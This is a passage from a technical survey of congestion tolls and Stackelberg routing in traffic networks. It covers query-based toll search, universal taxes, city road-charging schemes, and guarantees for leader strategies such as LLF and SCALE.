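The last guess gives the fast road's delay as $0.15+0.5x$, but the true delay is $x$, and the two agree only at the target load. In general, no number of queries can determine the latency functions. If a network has a single edge, all traffic uses it whatever the delay, and adding the same delay to both Pigou roads changes nobody's route. The method can finish because it doesn't have to learn the latency functions first. It can stop as soon as the posted tolls produce the target, even if its guess about the delays is still wrong.

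A polynomial number of queries can still be large. In $n$ dimensions, each step of the ellipsoid method is guaranteed to multiply the volume of the search region by at most $e^{-1/(2(n+1))}$. A network with 76 edges has $n=228$, so the volume is guaranteed to shrink by only about $0.2\%$ per step, and narrowing the region a thousandfold in every direction could take some 700,000 steps. That is feasible on a fast simulator, but not on real roads, where each query requires waiting for traffic to settle.

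### Curved latency functions and extra constraints

The same cuts work if latency functions are convex polynomials of a fixed degree, because the delay at a known load is still linear in the unknown coefficients. The equilibrium loads may be irrational, however. For example, if the fast road takes $x^2$ and has a toll of $0.5$, its load is $\sqrt{0.5}$, which cannot be written exactly in finitely many digits. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore assume that each query returns an approximate equilibrium, in which users' total delay plus tolls is close to what it would be if everyone were on a path with the lowest delay plus tolls. The method then finds tolls that bring every edge's load as close to the target as the authority wants, and each further digit of accuracy adds only polynomially many queries. For other convex functions, the unknowns are the delays at a grid of loads instead of the coefficients,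 and the method interpolates between them. The number of queries then also depends on how steeply delays can grow.

As with known latency functions, the authority can add linear conditions on the tolls, such as leaving some edges untolled or capping any user's total toll. The cap requires a separate condition for each path in use, but a longest-path calculation quickly finds a violated one. The method also covers users who value time differently, if the authority knows each group's value of time. It also works for splittable players when their equilibrium is unique, and it can then control each player's traffic on each edge.

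### How many queries are necessary

On series-parallel networks, the number of queries is roughly proportional to the number of edges $m$, apart from logarithmic factors. Tolls affect how traffic divides between two parallel pieces only through their difference, so the authority can find each difference by bisection. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that whenever the load misses the target, there are two parallel pieces where every edge of one has too much traffic and no edge of the other does. The toll on the first must then rise relative to the toll on the second. There are at most $m$ such pairs, and each needs a logarithmic number of halvings. As in the search for the Pigou toll, the authority needs to know only whether each edge has too much or too little traffic. If it observes approximate equilibria, the bound for a single commodity rises to about $m^3$ queries.

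For a single commodity on any network with linear latency functions, about $m^2$ queries are enough. The method first gets some traffic onto every edge that the target uses. It subsidizes one empty edge at a time, using bisection to find a subsidy that draws a little traffic there without emptying the edges already in use. The guaranteed traffic on an edge can be as small as $3^{-m}$ of the total, so each search may take a number of steps proportional to $m$, and this stage accounts for most of the queries. Ordinary tolls can produce the same flows, so actual subsidies aren't needed. As long as the same edges carry traffic, loads are a linear function of the tolls. The authority can therefore change one toll at a time by a small amount, record how every load responds, and solve a system of linear equations for the tolls it wants. This second stage takes about $m$ queries.

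No deterministic method can do much better than one query per edge. Suppose $m$ units of traffic must spread evenly over $m$ parallel roads. When empty, the roads have delays $0,2,4,\dots$ in an unknown order, and congestion adds at most 1 to each delay. An adversary who chooses the order as the queries come in can give the lowest unassigned delay to whichever unidentified road has the lowest toll. All the other unidentified roads then stay empty, so each query identifies at most one road. Networks of parallel roads are series-parallel, so the method for series-parallel networks is within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

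### Queries that direct vehicles

An authority that controls some of the vehicles can also search for a target without knowing the latency functions. Bhaskar and colleagues study this for a single commodity. In each query, the authority routes its own vehicles, up to a given share of the traffic, and observes where everyone else goes.

On a series-parallel network with strictly increasing latency functions, an authority that routes some of the traffic itself can reach the target in at most $m$ queries, fewer than the bound for tolls. Selfish users never take an edge that lies on no shortest path, so the authority must supply all the target traffic on such edges. It doesn't know at first which edges these are, so it begins by routing nothing. Whenever the result misses the target, some two parallel pieces of the network have too much traffic on one and too little on the other, and selfish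 users must avoid every edge of the underused piece. The authority fills those edges to their target loads and tries again. Each query that misses the target identifies at least one more such edge, and the final routing uses as few of the authority's vehicles as possible.

Suppose the target is $0.3$ on the fast road of the Pigou network. In the first query, everybody takes that road. The slow road is underused, so the authority sends $0.7$ there in the second query, and the remaining $0.3$ take the fast road. The search takes only two queries, but the authority must control 70% of the traffic, whereas a toll of $0.7$ produces the same split without controlling any. Small errors in the observations are also a bigger problem than with tolls, because the bound on the resulting error grows exponentially with the number of edges.

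For general networks, it is unknown how many queries the authority needs. Bhaskar and colleagues rule out one natural approach: learning latency functions that predict users' responses to every possible routing, then computing the answer from them. Their example is a Braess network with an extra road to which the authority can divert its vehicles. Selfish users take the shortcut only if the traffic entering the Braess part falls in a hidden interval, and finding that interval takes about $\sqrt d$ queries when total demand is $d$. This is exponential in the size of the problem, which grows with the number of digits in $d$. A demand of one million has only seven digits but requires about a thousand queries.

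It is NP-hard to decide whether users would respond alike under two sets of latency functions, even when both sets are given explicitly. This holds whether the authority sets tolls or directs some of the vehicles. When the latency functions are known, it is also NP-hard to route the authority's vehicles so that the average delay of the selfish vehicles is within a factor below $4/3$ of the minimum.

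### Unknown sensitivity to tolls

An authority may know how roads respond to traffic but not how people respond to money. Brown and Marden, in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, assume that a user's cost is the delay plus $s$ times the toll. The sensitivity $s$ is the inverse of the value of time, and the authority knows only that it lies between two positive limits. Since no fixed tolls can then guarantee the optimum, Brown and Marden propose tolls that vary with load,

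$$\tau_e(x)=\kappa\,\bigl(\ell_e(x)+x\,\ell_e'(x)\bigr),$$

where $\kappa$ is a large number. Like varying marginal-cost tolls, these require no knowledge of the network or the demands. Brown and Marden call them *universal* taxes.

To see why they work, add $s\tau_e(x)$ to the delay and divide by $1+\kappa s$, which doesn't change anybody's ranking of paths. The user's cost becomes

$$\ell_e(x)+\frac{\kappa s}{1+\kappa s}\,x\,\ell_e'(x).$$

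With the exact marginal-cost toll, the fraction would be 1. For $\kappa=10$, the fraction is $0.91$ at a sensitivity of 1 and $0.99$ at a sensitivity of 10, so users whose sensitivities differ tenfold behave almost alike. As $\kappa$ grows, the equilibrium approaches the optimum for any mixture of users.

In the Pigou network, the rule gives a toll of $2\kappa x$ on the fast road and $\kappa$ on the slow one. The table shows the results when all users have a sensitivity of 1 and when all have 10. The results for mixed populations fall between these two.

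| $\kappa$ | Fast-road load, sensitivity 1 | Fast-road load, sensitivity 10 | Tolls at sensitivity 1 (fast, slow) | Worst ratio to optimal total latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.524 | 1.33, 1 | 1.037 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.502 | 10.48, 10 | 1.001 |

With $\kappa=10$, a user with a sensitivity of 1 pays at least 10 for a trip that takes at most 1 unit of time. Only the difference between the two tolls affects which road users choose, and it is less than $0.5$. The rest of the toll is needed because the users' sensitivities are unknown. High tolls on both roads let the difference adjust sharply to small changes in load, so it settles at $0.48$ if users have a sensitivity of 1 and at $0.05$ if they have a sensitivity of 10. If users could choose not to travel, tolls this high would deter many of them.

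Brown and Marden also find the best tolls under a cap for parallel roads with linear latency functions, provided every road carries traffic when there are no tolls. These tolls have the form $\kappa_1a_ex+\kappa_2b_e$, where $b_e$ is the constant part of the delay and $\kappa_2<\kappa_1$. In the Pigou network with sensitivities from 1 to 10, the best $\kappa_2$ for $\kappa_1=1$ is $0.29$. No toll then exceeds 1, and total latency is at most $1.028$ times the optimum. Universal taxes with the same maximum guarantee only a factor of $1.083$.

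Authorities usually know more than this. Fujishima suggests dividing the wage distribution into bands and using the median wage in each band as that band's value of time.

### Learning while traffic adjusts

Cui, Fazel and Du (2024), in *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, also let the authority observe the delay on every edge. They aim for the optimum, but the authority can't calculate the optimal loads in advance without the latency functions, so it learns the marginal-cost toll as a function of load. It estimates the slope of a latency function from two nearby equilibria. If one toll gives a load and a delay of $0.5$ on the fast road and a slightly higher toll gives $0.49$ for both, the slope is 1 and the marginal-cost toll at a load of $0.5$ is $0.5$. The algorithm collects such estimates at a grid of loads and interpolates between them.

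Sometimes a small change in a toll has no effect, because everyone or no one in a commodity uses the edge. The algorithm then moves tolls to the point where users are about to switch, so that another small change reveals new information. It also makes every toll rise at least slightly with load, so that a small change can't cause a large shift in traffic.

For $m$ edges, the number of rounds is at most proportional to $m^2\beta/\varepsilon$, where $\beta$ limits how steeply delays can rise and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted excess in total latency. With Cui and colleagues' constants, the bound for two roads with $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ is 4,800 rounds, which would take more than ninety years at one round a week. The bound is a worst case, and they note that the algorithm can also use observations made before traffic has settled.

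Other methods adjust tolls without waiting for an equilibrium. In *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021), the authority revises tolls continually but more slowly than drivers revise their routes. In simulations, loads and tolls ended up close to their optimal values and stayed there.

*Zeroth-order* methods use even less structure. They treat the whole network as a black box that turns tolls into a score, such as total latency. The authority picks a random direction, tries a set of tolls on either side of the current one along that direction, and moves toward the better set. In the Pigou network, tolls of $0.1$ and $0.3$ on the fast road give total latencies of $0.91$ and $0.79$, so an authority at $0.2$ should raise its toll. The score has kinks, and so no slope, at tolls where a path gains its first user or loses its last. Averaging over random directions gets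 around this problem. To pursue a target load, the authority could use the distance from the target as the score.

*Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Masiha, Elahi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a method approaches a point where no small change clearly helps. That point need not be the best one, so the guarantee is weaker than the ellipsoid method's. The paper tests the method on parts of the Winnipeg, Chicago and Philadelphia networks, with 82 to 176 edges. Compared with an older method that differentiates through the equilibrium calculation, each step was about 23 times as fast on the Winnipeg network and 61 times as fast on the Chicago network, with similar total latency. On the Philadelphia network, the older method needed 194 gigabytes of memory and completed no more than five steps in ten hours. But the tests adjusted the capacities of edges,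 not tolls, and the program computed each equilibrium from known latency functions. The tests show that the method saves computing time, but not how many real tolls an authority would have to try.

*Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders* (Fischer and Paccagnan, 2026) comes closer to that question. An authority knows its own goal exactly but not how traffic will respond to tolls, so the method estimates only that response and calculates the rest. On 225 random networks with 12 to 119 edges, it did better than the fully black-box method every time. It still did better when it observed only three equilibria per step and the black-box method observed eight. The goal in these tests was toll revenue minus a penalty for high tolls. Each run still used about 450 toll vectors over 150 steps.

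### How cities set road charges

Cities have far fewer chances to experiment, and they usually aim for something simpler than a load on every edge. Singapore's Land Transport Authority comes closest to the search described here. It charges drivers at points on the road network, at rates that vary by place and time of day. By its own account, it reviews the rates every quarter to keep traffic at 45 to 65 km/h on expressways and 20 to 30 km/h on other main roads. It raises a charge when speeds fall below the range and lowers it when they rise above. This requires no latency function, and because the target is a range, small fluctuations in speed don't lead to repeated changes in the charges.

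A target speed works differently from a target load, though. If rain or roadworks slow a road, maintaining its speed means admitting fewer vehicles, while a target load would stay the same. A speed range also allows more than one traffic pattern. Suppose the authority in the Pigou network wants the fast road's delay to stay between $0.3$ and $0.6$. Any toll from $0.4$ to $0.7$ achieves this, but total latency varies from $0.75$ to $0.79$ depending on the toll, and the rule gives the authority no way to find the best one.

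Beijing has no such charge, but *The Marginal Cost of Traffic Congestion and Road Pricing* (Yang, Purevjav and Li, 2020), cited by Graf and colleagues, estimates what one would do. The study measured how speed responds to traffic instead of searching for tolls. The city bans each car from the roads on one weekday, according to the last digit of its license plate. Few plates end in 4, which many people consider unlucky, so more cars are on the road on days when the ban covers that digit. Yang and colleagues used this variation to estimate the delay that an extra car causes. Their model predicts that optimal charges would raise speeds in the city center by about 11%.

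Since January 2025, New York has charged most cars \$9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in the daytime. In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) compared traffic there with traffic in other American cities. They found that speeds rose by more than a tenth inside the zone, and also rose on the roads outside it that drivers use to get there.

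In a routing game, a zone charge is the same toll on every edge leading into the zone, with no toll on the edges inside. It can lead people to take the subway, stay at home or drive around the zone, but it can't move traffic from one street inside the zone to another, because drivers pay the same whichever streets they use there. With only one number to choose, the authority can generally aim for only one total, such as how many vehicles enter each day. It can find the charge that produces that total by bisection, but it can't control the load on each street.

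## Controlling part of the traffic: the least share that reaches the optimum

An authority that cannot charge for using a network may still be able to route some of the traffic. A telecom operator can assign paths to its customers' private networks, and a city may one day route connected cars. In *Stackelberg routing*, the authority routes its share of the traffic first, and everyone else then chooses routes selfishly. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm commits first and the others respond.

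The authority is the *leader*. It controls a share $\alpha$ of the traffic and puts a load $s_e$ on each edge. The remaining users, the *followers*, are each negligible and take the leader's traffic as given. An edge that also carries $t_e$ units of followers has delay $\ell_e(s_e+t_e)$. The followers settle into a Wardrop equilibrium at these delays, called the *induced equilibrium*. The leader's traffic only shifts each latency function, so the earlier uniqueness result still applies, and if all latency functions strictly increase, the leader's routing leads to exactly one total load on each edge.

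In the Pigou network, followers take the fast road as long as its delay is below 1. A leader who sends a share $\alpha$ of the traffic down the slow road leaves a load of $1-\alpha$ on the fast one, the same load that a toll of $\alpha$ would produce. To reach the optimum, the leader must send half the traffic down the slow road. With a share of $0.3$, the lowest total latency it can achieve is $0.79$. Putting any of that $0.3$ on the fast road would be a waste, because followers would have filled the space anyway.

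### How the number of followers matters

*Achieving Network Optima Using Stackelberg Routing Strategies* (Korilis, Lazar and Orda, 1997) studies parallel links where data packets queue. A link with capacity $c$ and load $x$ has delay $1/(c-x)$, the average time in a standard model of a queue with random arrivals, which grows without limit as the load approaches capacity. *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games* (Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis, 2005) reports that Korilis, Lazar and Orda computed the least share a leader needs to impose the optimum on any finite number of followers, each with a sizable amount of traffic to divide among the links. They proved that this share never falls as the number of followers grows.

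The Pigou network shows that the number of followers matters even when delays are linear. A single follower who controls all the remaining traffic takes account of the delay to its own vehicles, so it puts half a unit on the fast road if it has that much. A leader of any size can therefore reach the optimum. This fails with two followers. At the optimal load, extra traffic on the fast road adds to a follower's total delay at a rate of $0.5$ plus its own load there, which is less than the slow road's rate of 1 unless that follower owns all the traffic on the fast road. Both followers therefore put all their traffic on the fast road, and the leader again needs half of the total.

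Korilis, Lazar and Orda also considered simple followers, who send their traffic over whichever link currently has the least delay. They conjectured that a leader cannot impose the optimum when there are infinitely many such followers. A leader who controls all the traffic can impose it, so the open question was whether any smaller share is enough.

### Filling the links that selfish users neglect

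Kaporis and colleagues' OpTop algorithm finds the least share of traffic a leader must control to reach the optimum on parallel links with strictly increasing latency functions. It first computes the optimal load on every link, then the loads that would result if all the traffic were routed selfishly. Wherever the selfish load is below the optimal one, the leader supplies the whole optimal load. OpTop then removes those links and their traffic, and recomputes the selfish loads for the rest. It stops when the selfish and optimal loads agree on every remaining link.

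Kaporis and colleagues give an example with one unit of traffic and five links with queueing delays. The last column below follows from the optimal loads:

| Link | Capacity | Selfish load | Optimal load | Selfish load in round 2 | Delay at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.452 | 0.402 | 0.420 | 5.05 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.092 | 0.115 | removed | 7.98 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.152 | 0.160 | removed | 7.13 |
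| 4 | 0.2 | 0.052 | 0.086 | removed | 8.74 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.252 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 6.18 |

In the first round, links 2, 3 and 4 have too little traffic, so the leader fills them with $0.360$ units in total. The other $0.640$ units then divide between links 1 and 5. Link 5 had too much traffic at first, but the leader has moved enough traffic elsewhere to make link 1 more attractive, so link 5 now has too little and the leader fills it as well. The remaining $0.402$ units can only take link 1, and they are exactly its optimal load. The leader has used about $0.598$ of the traffic ($0.5983$ with the paper's rounding).

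Directing three fifths of the traffic reduces the average delay by only 7%, from $6.76$ when everyone chooses selfishly to $6.30$ at the optimum.

### Why no smaller share is enough

Kaporis and colleagues' proof is based on how followers respond to the leader. If the leader puts no more on any link than selfish users would have put there (its selfish load), followers bring every link up to that load, and the outcome is the same as with no leader. If the leader puts at least the selfish load on some link, followers stay off that link, whatever the leader does elsewhere. Followers never raise a link above its selfish load in either case, so a link whose optimal load is higher than its selfish load must get all of its optimal load from the leader. Once it has that load, it no longer affects the followers' choices, and the same reasoning applies to the remaining links.

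The delays in the last column give the same number more directly. Link 1 is the fastest at the optimum, so followers would use only that link, and the leader has to supply all the traffic on the other four. On any set of parallel links, the least share the leader must control is the share of traffic that the optimum puts on all links except the fastest.

The conjecture is therefore false for parallel links. The fastest link at the optimum always carries some traffic, because if it were empty, moving a little traffic onto it from a slower link would lower total latency. The followers can use that link, so the leader never needs to control all the traffic.

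### The smallest share that helps at all

A leader with too little traffic to reach the optimum may still improve on the selfish outcome, but one with very little may change nothing. In *Stackelberg Thresholds in Network Routing Games or the Value of Altruism*, Sharma and Williamson (2009) proved that, for parallel links with linear latency functions, the share at which improvement begins is the smallest load under selfish routing among the links that carry less than their optimal load.

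In the Pigou network, the slow road carries no traffic under selfish routing, so a leader who controls any share of the traffic can lower total latency. If the slow road instead has delay $0.5+0.5x$, it carries a third of the traffic under selfish routing and half at the optimum. A leader who controls up to a third of the traffic then has no effect, because for every vehicle it sends down the slow road, a follower moves to the fast one. With a share of $0.4$, the leader can lower total latency from $0.667$ to $0.64$, and with half the traffic it reaches the optimum of $0.625$.

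The theorem does not cover the five-link example because its latency functions are curved, but the threshold there is also the smallest selfish load, $0.052$ on link 4. A leader with $8.6\%$ of the traffic can fill link 4 to its optimal load, which lowers the average delay to $6.59$. This achieves more than a third of the possible gain with a seventh of the controlled traffic needed for the full gain.

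### Networks with more than parallel links

In *The Price of Optimum in Stackelberg Games on Arbitrary Single Commodity Networks...*, Kaporis and Spirakis (2009) extended the result to any network with a single commodity. The calculation holds each edge's delay at its value in the optimum, much as the duality theorem does for tolls. At those delays, followers use only the shortest paths from the origin to the destination. The leader computes how much traffic fits on these paths without exceeding the optimal load on any edge, which is a standard maximum-flow problem. The leader can leave that much traffic to the followers and has to route the rest.

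In the Braess network with one unit of traffic, the leader must control all of it to reach the optimum. The optimum leaves the shortcut empty even though the path over it is then the fastest, so any follower would take it. A toll on the shortcut alone would be enough to prevent this. The guarantee for parallel links, that the leader can always reach the optimum without controlling all the traffic, therefore does not extend to general networks.

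The share also depends on demand. If only $0.8$ units travel through the Braess network, the optimum sends $0.2$ of them over the shortcut. Followers can supply those $0.2$ units, so the leader must control the other $0.6$, or 75% of the traffic. At a demand of $0.5$, the optimum sends everyone over the shortcut, so no leader is needed.

*Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (Sharon, Albert and colleagues, 2017) gives a linear program for several commodities that finds the largest amount of selfish traffic compatible with the optimum. Its variables are the amounts of selfish traffic from each origin on each edge. The total selfish traffic on an edge cannot exceed the optimal load, and selfish traffic can use only paths that have both the least delay and the least marginal cost at the optimum.

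The delay condition is needed because followers would refuse a slower path. The marginal-cost condition is needed because an edge's optimal load may consist of other commodities' trips. A path can be the fastest for one commodity and have plenty of optimal load on every edge, even though no optimal flow sends that commodity along it. Followers who took it would use up room that the other trips need. In one example from Sharon and colleagues, the program without this condition would allow $2.63$ units of selfish traffic, but the true maximum is $1.63$.

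When the program was applied to realistic road networks, between 13% and 54% of drivers had to comply for traffic to reach the optimum. These figures assume that the authority can choose who complies. The program calculates how many drivers are needed for each combination of origin and destination, and the same number of drivers making other trips might not be enough. It can also test whether a given group is sufficient. If it isn't, finding the best routes for that group is NP-hard.

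### Who would agree to take the slow road?

At the optimum of the Pigou network, each driver whom the leader sends down the slow road could halve their travel time by taking the other road instead. This is a problem for a city that relies on volunteers, but not for a leader that owns its vehicles.

Sharon and colleagues suggest an opt-in toll to avoid the public opposition that compulsory road pricing tends to provoke. Drivers receive money for signing up and then pay a toll on every road they use, while their navigation system picks the route with the lowest total of time and tolls. In the Pigou network, each volunteer spends $0.5$ more units of time than a driver who stays out of the scheme, so half the population needs a net payment of $0.5$ each. These payments total $0.25$, exactly the total latency that the scheme saves. A compulsory toll would raise $0.25$ instead, so the choice between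 the two is largely about who keeps the gain. Counting both time and money, each driver bears $0.5$ under the opt-in scheme and $1$ under the compulsory toll.

Without money, an adviser has to rely on drivers' willingness to lose a little time. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) models several competing services, each of which recommends routes to its own users to minimize their average cost. Users obey if ignoring the advice would gain them no more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$ on average. In a numerical example on the Braess network, a higher tolerance can lower costs, but the outcome can remain worse than the optimum and worse than what the services could achieve by pooling their users. In the Pigou network, if drivers tolerate a loss of $0.2$, even a single service advising all of them can send only a fifth down the slow road, the same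 result as with a toll of $0.2$.

### Taking turns

Drivers might accept a slow route more readily if they didn't have to take it every day. Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, propose that connected vehicles take turns on the slow routes. The traffic on each route is optimal every day, and the drivers rotate until everyone with the same trip has had the same average travel time. In the Pigou network, drivers would alternate between the two roads and average $0.75$, compared with 1 under selfish routing.

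In one of their examples, 18 drivers share three routes:

| Route | Drivers each day | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 6 | 14 minutes |
| 3 | 8 | 9 minutes |

The average is 12 minutes. If the drivers stand in a circle and each moves up one place a day, everyone reaches that average after 18 days. Moving up two places a day takes 9 days, because all three group sizes are even. Splitting the drivers into two groups is faster. Eight drivers alternate between routes 1 and 3, which average 12 minutes over two days, while the other ten share the remaining places on routes 2 and 3 and reach the same average in five days.

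The scheme assumes that all drivers comply, that the same people make the same trips every day, and that travel times depend only on how many vehicles take each route. Under these assumptions, Hoffmann and colleagues computed cycles for 2,078 origin–destination pairs in a model of Barcelona. Half the cycles took 11 days or less, but 5% took more than 90 and the longest took 777. They report a saving of 670 vehicle-hours a day, or 3% of travel time, though the total travel times in their table give about 490 hours, or a little over 2%. The burden to be shared is usually small, since the fastest and slowest routes differ by less than a minute for 80% of the pairs.

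A simpler rule achieves only approximate equality by assigning the fastest routes each day to the drivers who have lost the most time so far. It also works when demand or travel times change. After ten days, 7% of the initial inequity remained in Barcelona, and between 3% and 16% remained in four other networks. Hoffmann and colleagues measure inequity by squared differences in travel time, so 7% means that typical differences were still about a quarter of their original size.

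Rotation evens out travel times only among people making the same trip. For 17.5% of the origin-destination pairs in Barcelona, the average trip is slower at the optimum than under selfish routing, and rotation cannot change that average. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest looking for the best traffic pattern that leaves no pair worse off on average, but they do not yet have a practical way to compute it.

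The greater difficulty is keeping drivers in the scheme. Hoffmann and colleagues call the cycle an equilibrium when everyone does better than under selfish routing, which gives the population as a whole a reason to prefer it but doesn't give any one driver a reason to stay. If one driver quits the Pigou rotation, the others keep taking turns, and the driver who left can take the fast road every day in time $0.5$ instead of an average of $0.75$. Hoffmann and colleagues mention expelling disobedient drivers as an optional measure, but this would not punish drivers who could still use the roads.

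If only the leader's vehicles rotate among routes, they must still cover the slow ones. In the five-link example, their average delay is $7.15$, compared with $5.05$ for the followers and $6.76$ for everyone when there is no leader. Rotation would even out the delays among the leader's vehicles but leave their average at $7.15$. Hoffmann and colleagues leave open whether rotation can work in mixed traffic.

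## Controlling a fixed share of the traffic: guarantees and limits

A leader whose share $\alpha$ of the traffic is too small to reach the optimum has to decide where routing that traffic reduces total latency the most. Roughgarden's *Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (2004) proposed two simple strategies that start from the optimal routing of all the traffic. *Largest latency first* (LLF) fills the optimum's paths to their optimal levels, from slowest to fastest, until the leader's traffic runs out. SCALE puts $\alpha$ times the optimal load on every edge.

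Suppose the leader controls a quarter of the traffic in the Pigou network. LLF sends that quarter down the slow road and the followers take the fast road, so total latency is $0.75^2+0.25=0.8125$, or $1.083$ times the optimum. SCALE splits the leader's traffic evenly between the two roads. The followers still take the fast road, so its load is $0.875$ and total latency is $0.8906$, or $1.1875$ times the optimum.

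On the Braess network, SCALE can be a better choice than LLF. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) shows that with one unit of traffic, all followers take the shortcut whatever the leader does. The two outer paths are equally slow at the optimum, so if the leader controls a quarter of the traffic, LLF may put all of it on one of them, for a total latency of $1.8125$. SCALE divides it between them, for a total of $1.78125$, the lowest that a leader with this share can achieve.

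Both strategies keep the leader's load on each edge at or below the optimal load. Correa and Stier-Moses, in *Stackelberg Routing in Atomic Network Games*, prove that a leader who respects this limit cannot raise the ratio above the price of anarchy for the same family of latency functions. A leader who ignores it can make trips much slower. Suppose ten parallel roads, each with delay $4x$, are joined by connectors with no delay, so that one long path runs over all ten roads in turn. Without a leader, each road carries a tenth of the traffic and every trip takes $0.4$. If the leader sends a quarter of the traffic along the long path, the load on every road rises to $0.325$ and even the followers' trips take $1.3$.

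### Guarantees on parallel links

Roughgarden proved that on parallel links with linear latency functions, LLF keeps total latency within $4/(3+\alpha)$ times the optimum. When the leader controls a quarter of the traffic, this bound is $1.231$, well above the ratio of $1.083$ in the Pigou network. No strategy can guarantee a lower ratio. If the fast road in the Pigou network takes $4x/3$ instead of $x$, selfish routing already puts exactly a quarter of the traffic on the slow road, so a leader with a quarter has no effect. Total latency stays at 1, while the optimum is $0.8125$, a ratio of $1.231$.

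For arbitrary latency functions, the price of anarchy has no upper limit even on two links. LLF keeps the ratio to at most $1/\alpha$ on any number of parallel links. Correa and Stier-Moses give a short two-step proof, which is easiest to follow when delays strictly increase.

First, no link that the leader uses ends up with more than its optimal load. Suppose one did. The leader never exceeds the optimal load, so there must be followers on that link, and their delay is higher than the link's delay at the optimum. Any link that ends up with no more than its optimal load has a delay at least as high as the followers' delay, since otherwise they would switch to it. At the optimum it is therefore slower than the first link, so LLF must have filled it to its optimal load before using the first link. That leaves at least one link above its optimal load and none below, which is impossible because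 the total amount of traffic is the same as at the optimum. The leader's vehicles together therefore spend no more time than all vehicles do at the optimum.

Second, followers use only the fastest links, so their average delay is no higher than that of the leader's vehicles. The leader's vehicles are a share $\alpha$ of the traffic, and their total latency is at most the optimal total latency $C(f^*)$. The total latency of all traffic is therefore at most $C(f^*)/\alpha$.

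A leader with a quarter of the traffic can thus guarantee a total latency of at most four times the optimum, and no smaller factor holds for every network. Suppose the fast road takes almost no time until its load is close to $0.75$, and its delay then rises steeply to reach 1 at $0.75$. The followers alone fill it to that point, so every trip takes 1 and the total latency is 1. The optimum would keep the load slightly lower, and the total latency would be little more than $0.25$.

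Latency functions that steep are unusual. Swamy proved that if the price of anarchy for a family of latency functions is $\rho$, LLF reduces the ratio on parallel links to at most $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\rho$. For polynomials of degree 4, $\rho$ is about $2.15$, so controlling a quarter of the traffic guarantees a ratio of at most about $1.86$. The ratio can be far lower than this bound. If the fast road in the Pigou network has latency $x^4$, LLF with a quarter of the traffic lowers the ratio from $2.15$ to $1.05$.

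Finding the leader's best strategy is much harder than applying LLF. Roughgarden proved it NP-hard even on parallel links with linear latency functions. However, *Improved Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (Anil Kumar and Marathe, 2001) gives an approximation scheme for parallel links with polynomial latency functions, which lets the leader get as close to the best strategy as it likes in polynomial time.

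### Guarantees on larger networks

On series-parallel networks, Swamy proved that LLF keeps the ratio to at most $1+1/\alpha$ for any latency functions, and Correa and Stier-Moses independently found the same bound. The proof uses the fact that if two flows on such a network carry the same amount of traffic, the first uses some path on which no edge carries more of the second flow than of the first. Let the first flow be the part of the optimum that the leader has not supplied, and let the second be the followers' traffic. Then no edge on that path exceeds its optimal load, so the followers' delay is at most the path's delay at the optimum. Because LLF fills the slowest paths first, this delay is at most that of the fastest path LLF uses, which is at most $C(f^*)/\alpha$ at the optimum when there is one unit of traffic. The extra 1 in the bound covers edges that only the leader's vehicles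 use.

The Braess network lacks this property, and Correa and Stier-Moses use such a network to show that LLF can do badly even when the leader controls almost all the traffic. Let the two congestible edges take almost no time at a load of one half, but one unit of time at a slightly higher load. The optimum sends half the traffic along each outer path, and every trip takes about 1. Suppose the leader controls almost all the traffic. LLF fills one outer path completely and the other almost completely. The few followers take the shortcut path, which pushes the load on the filled path's congestible edge just over one half. Trips on that path take 2, and total latency is about $1.5$. The followers' share can be arbitrarily small if the latency functions are steep enough. The guarantee of $1/\alpha$ would require the ratio of total latency to the optimum to approach 1 as that share shrinks, so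 it does not carry over to general networks.

With linear latency functions, a leader can do much better. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, in *Stackelberg strategies for selfish routing in general multicommodity networks* (2009), proved that SCALE keeps the ratio to at most

$$\frac{(1+\sqrt{1-\alpha})^2}{1+2\sqrt{1-\alpha}}$$

on any network with any number of commodities. The table compares this with the guarantees for parallel links:

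| Leader's share | SCALE, any network, linear delays | LLF, parallel links, linear delays | LLF, parallel links, any delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 1.275 | 1.231 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.207 | 1.143 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.067 | 1.333 |

No strategy can guarantee less than $4/(3+\alpha)$, even on two links, so SCALE's guarantee is within 6% of the best possible at every share. Bonifaci and colleagues prove with a simpler argument that the bound for SCALE also holds for concave latency functions and is exact for infinitely many shares, including three quarters. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) extends SCALE to roads that human drivers share with centrally routed autonomous cars, again with linear latency functions.

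### Why no strategy works on every network

Roughgarden asked whether, for arbitrary latency functions, some strategy keeps the ratio on every network below a number that depends only on $\alpha$. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that no strategy does when the share is below 1.

The construction resembles a highway with $k$ sections in a row. Long-distance drivers make up $(1-\alpha)/2$ of the traffic and must use every section. Each section also has a group of local drivers, $(1+\alpha)/(2k)$ of the traffic, who can use either that section or a side road whose delay is always 1. A section has no delay when only long-distance drivers use it. Its delay grows as local drivers join and reaches 1 when the whole group is on it.

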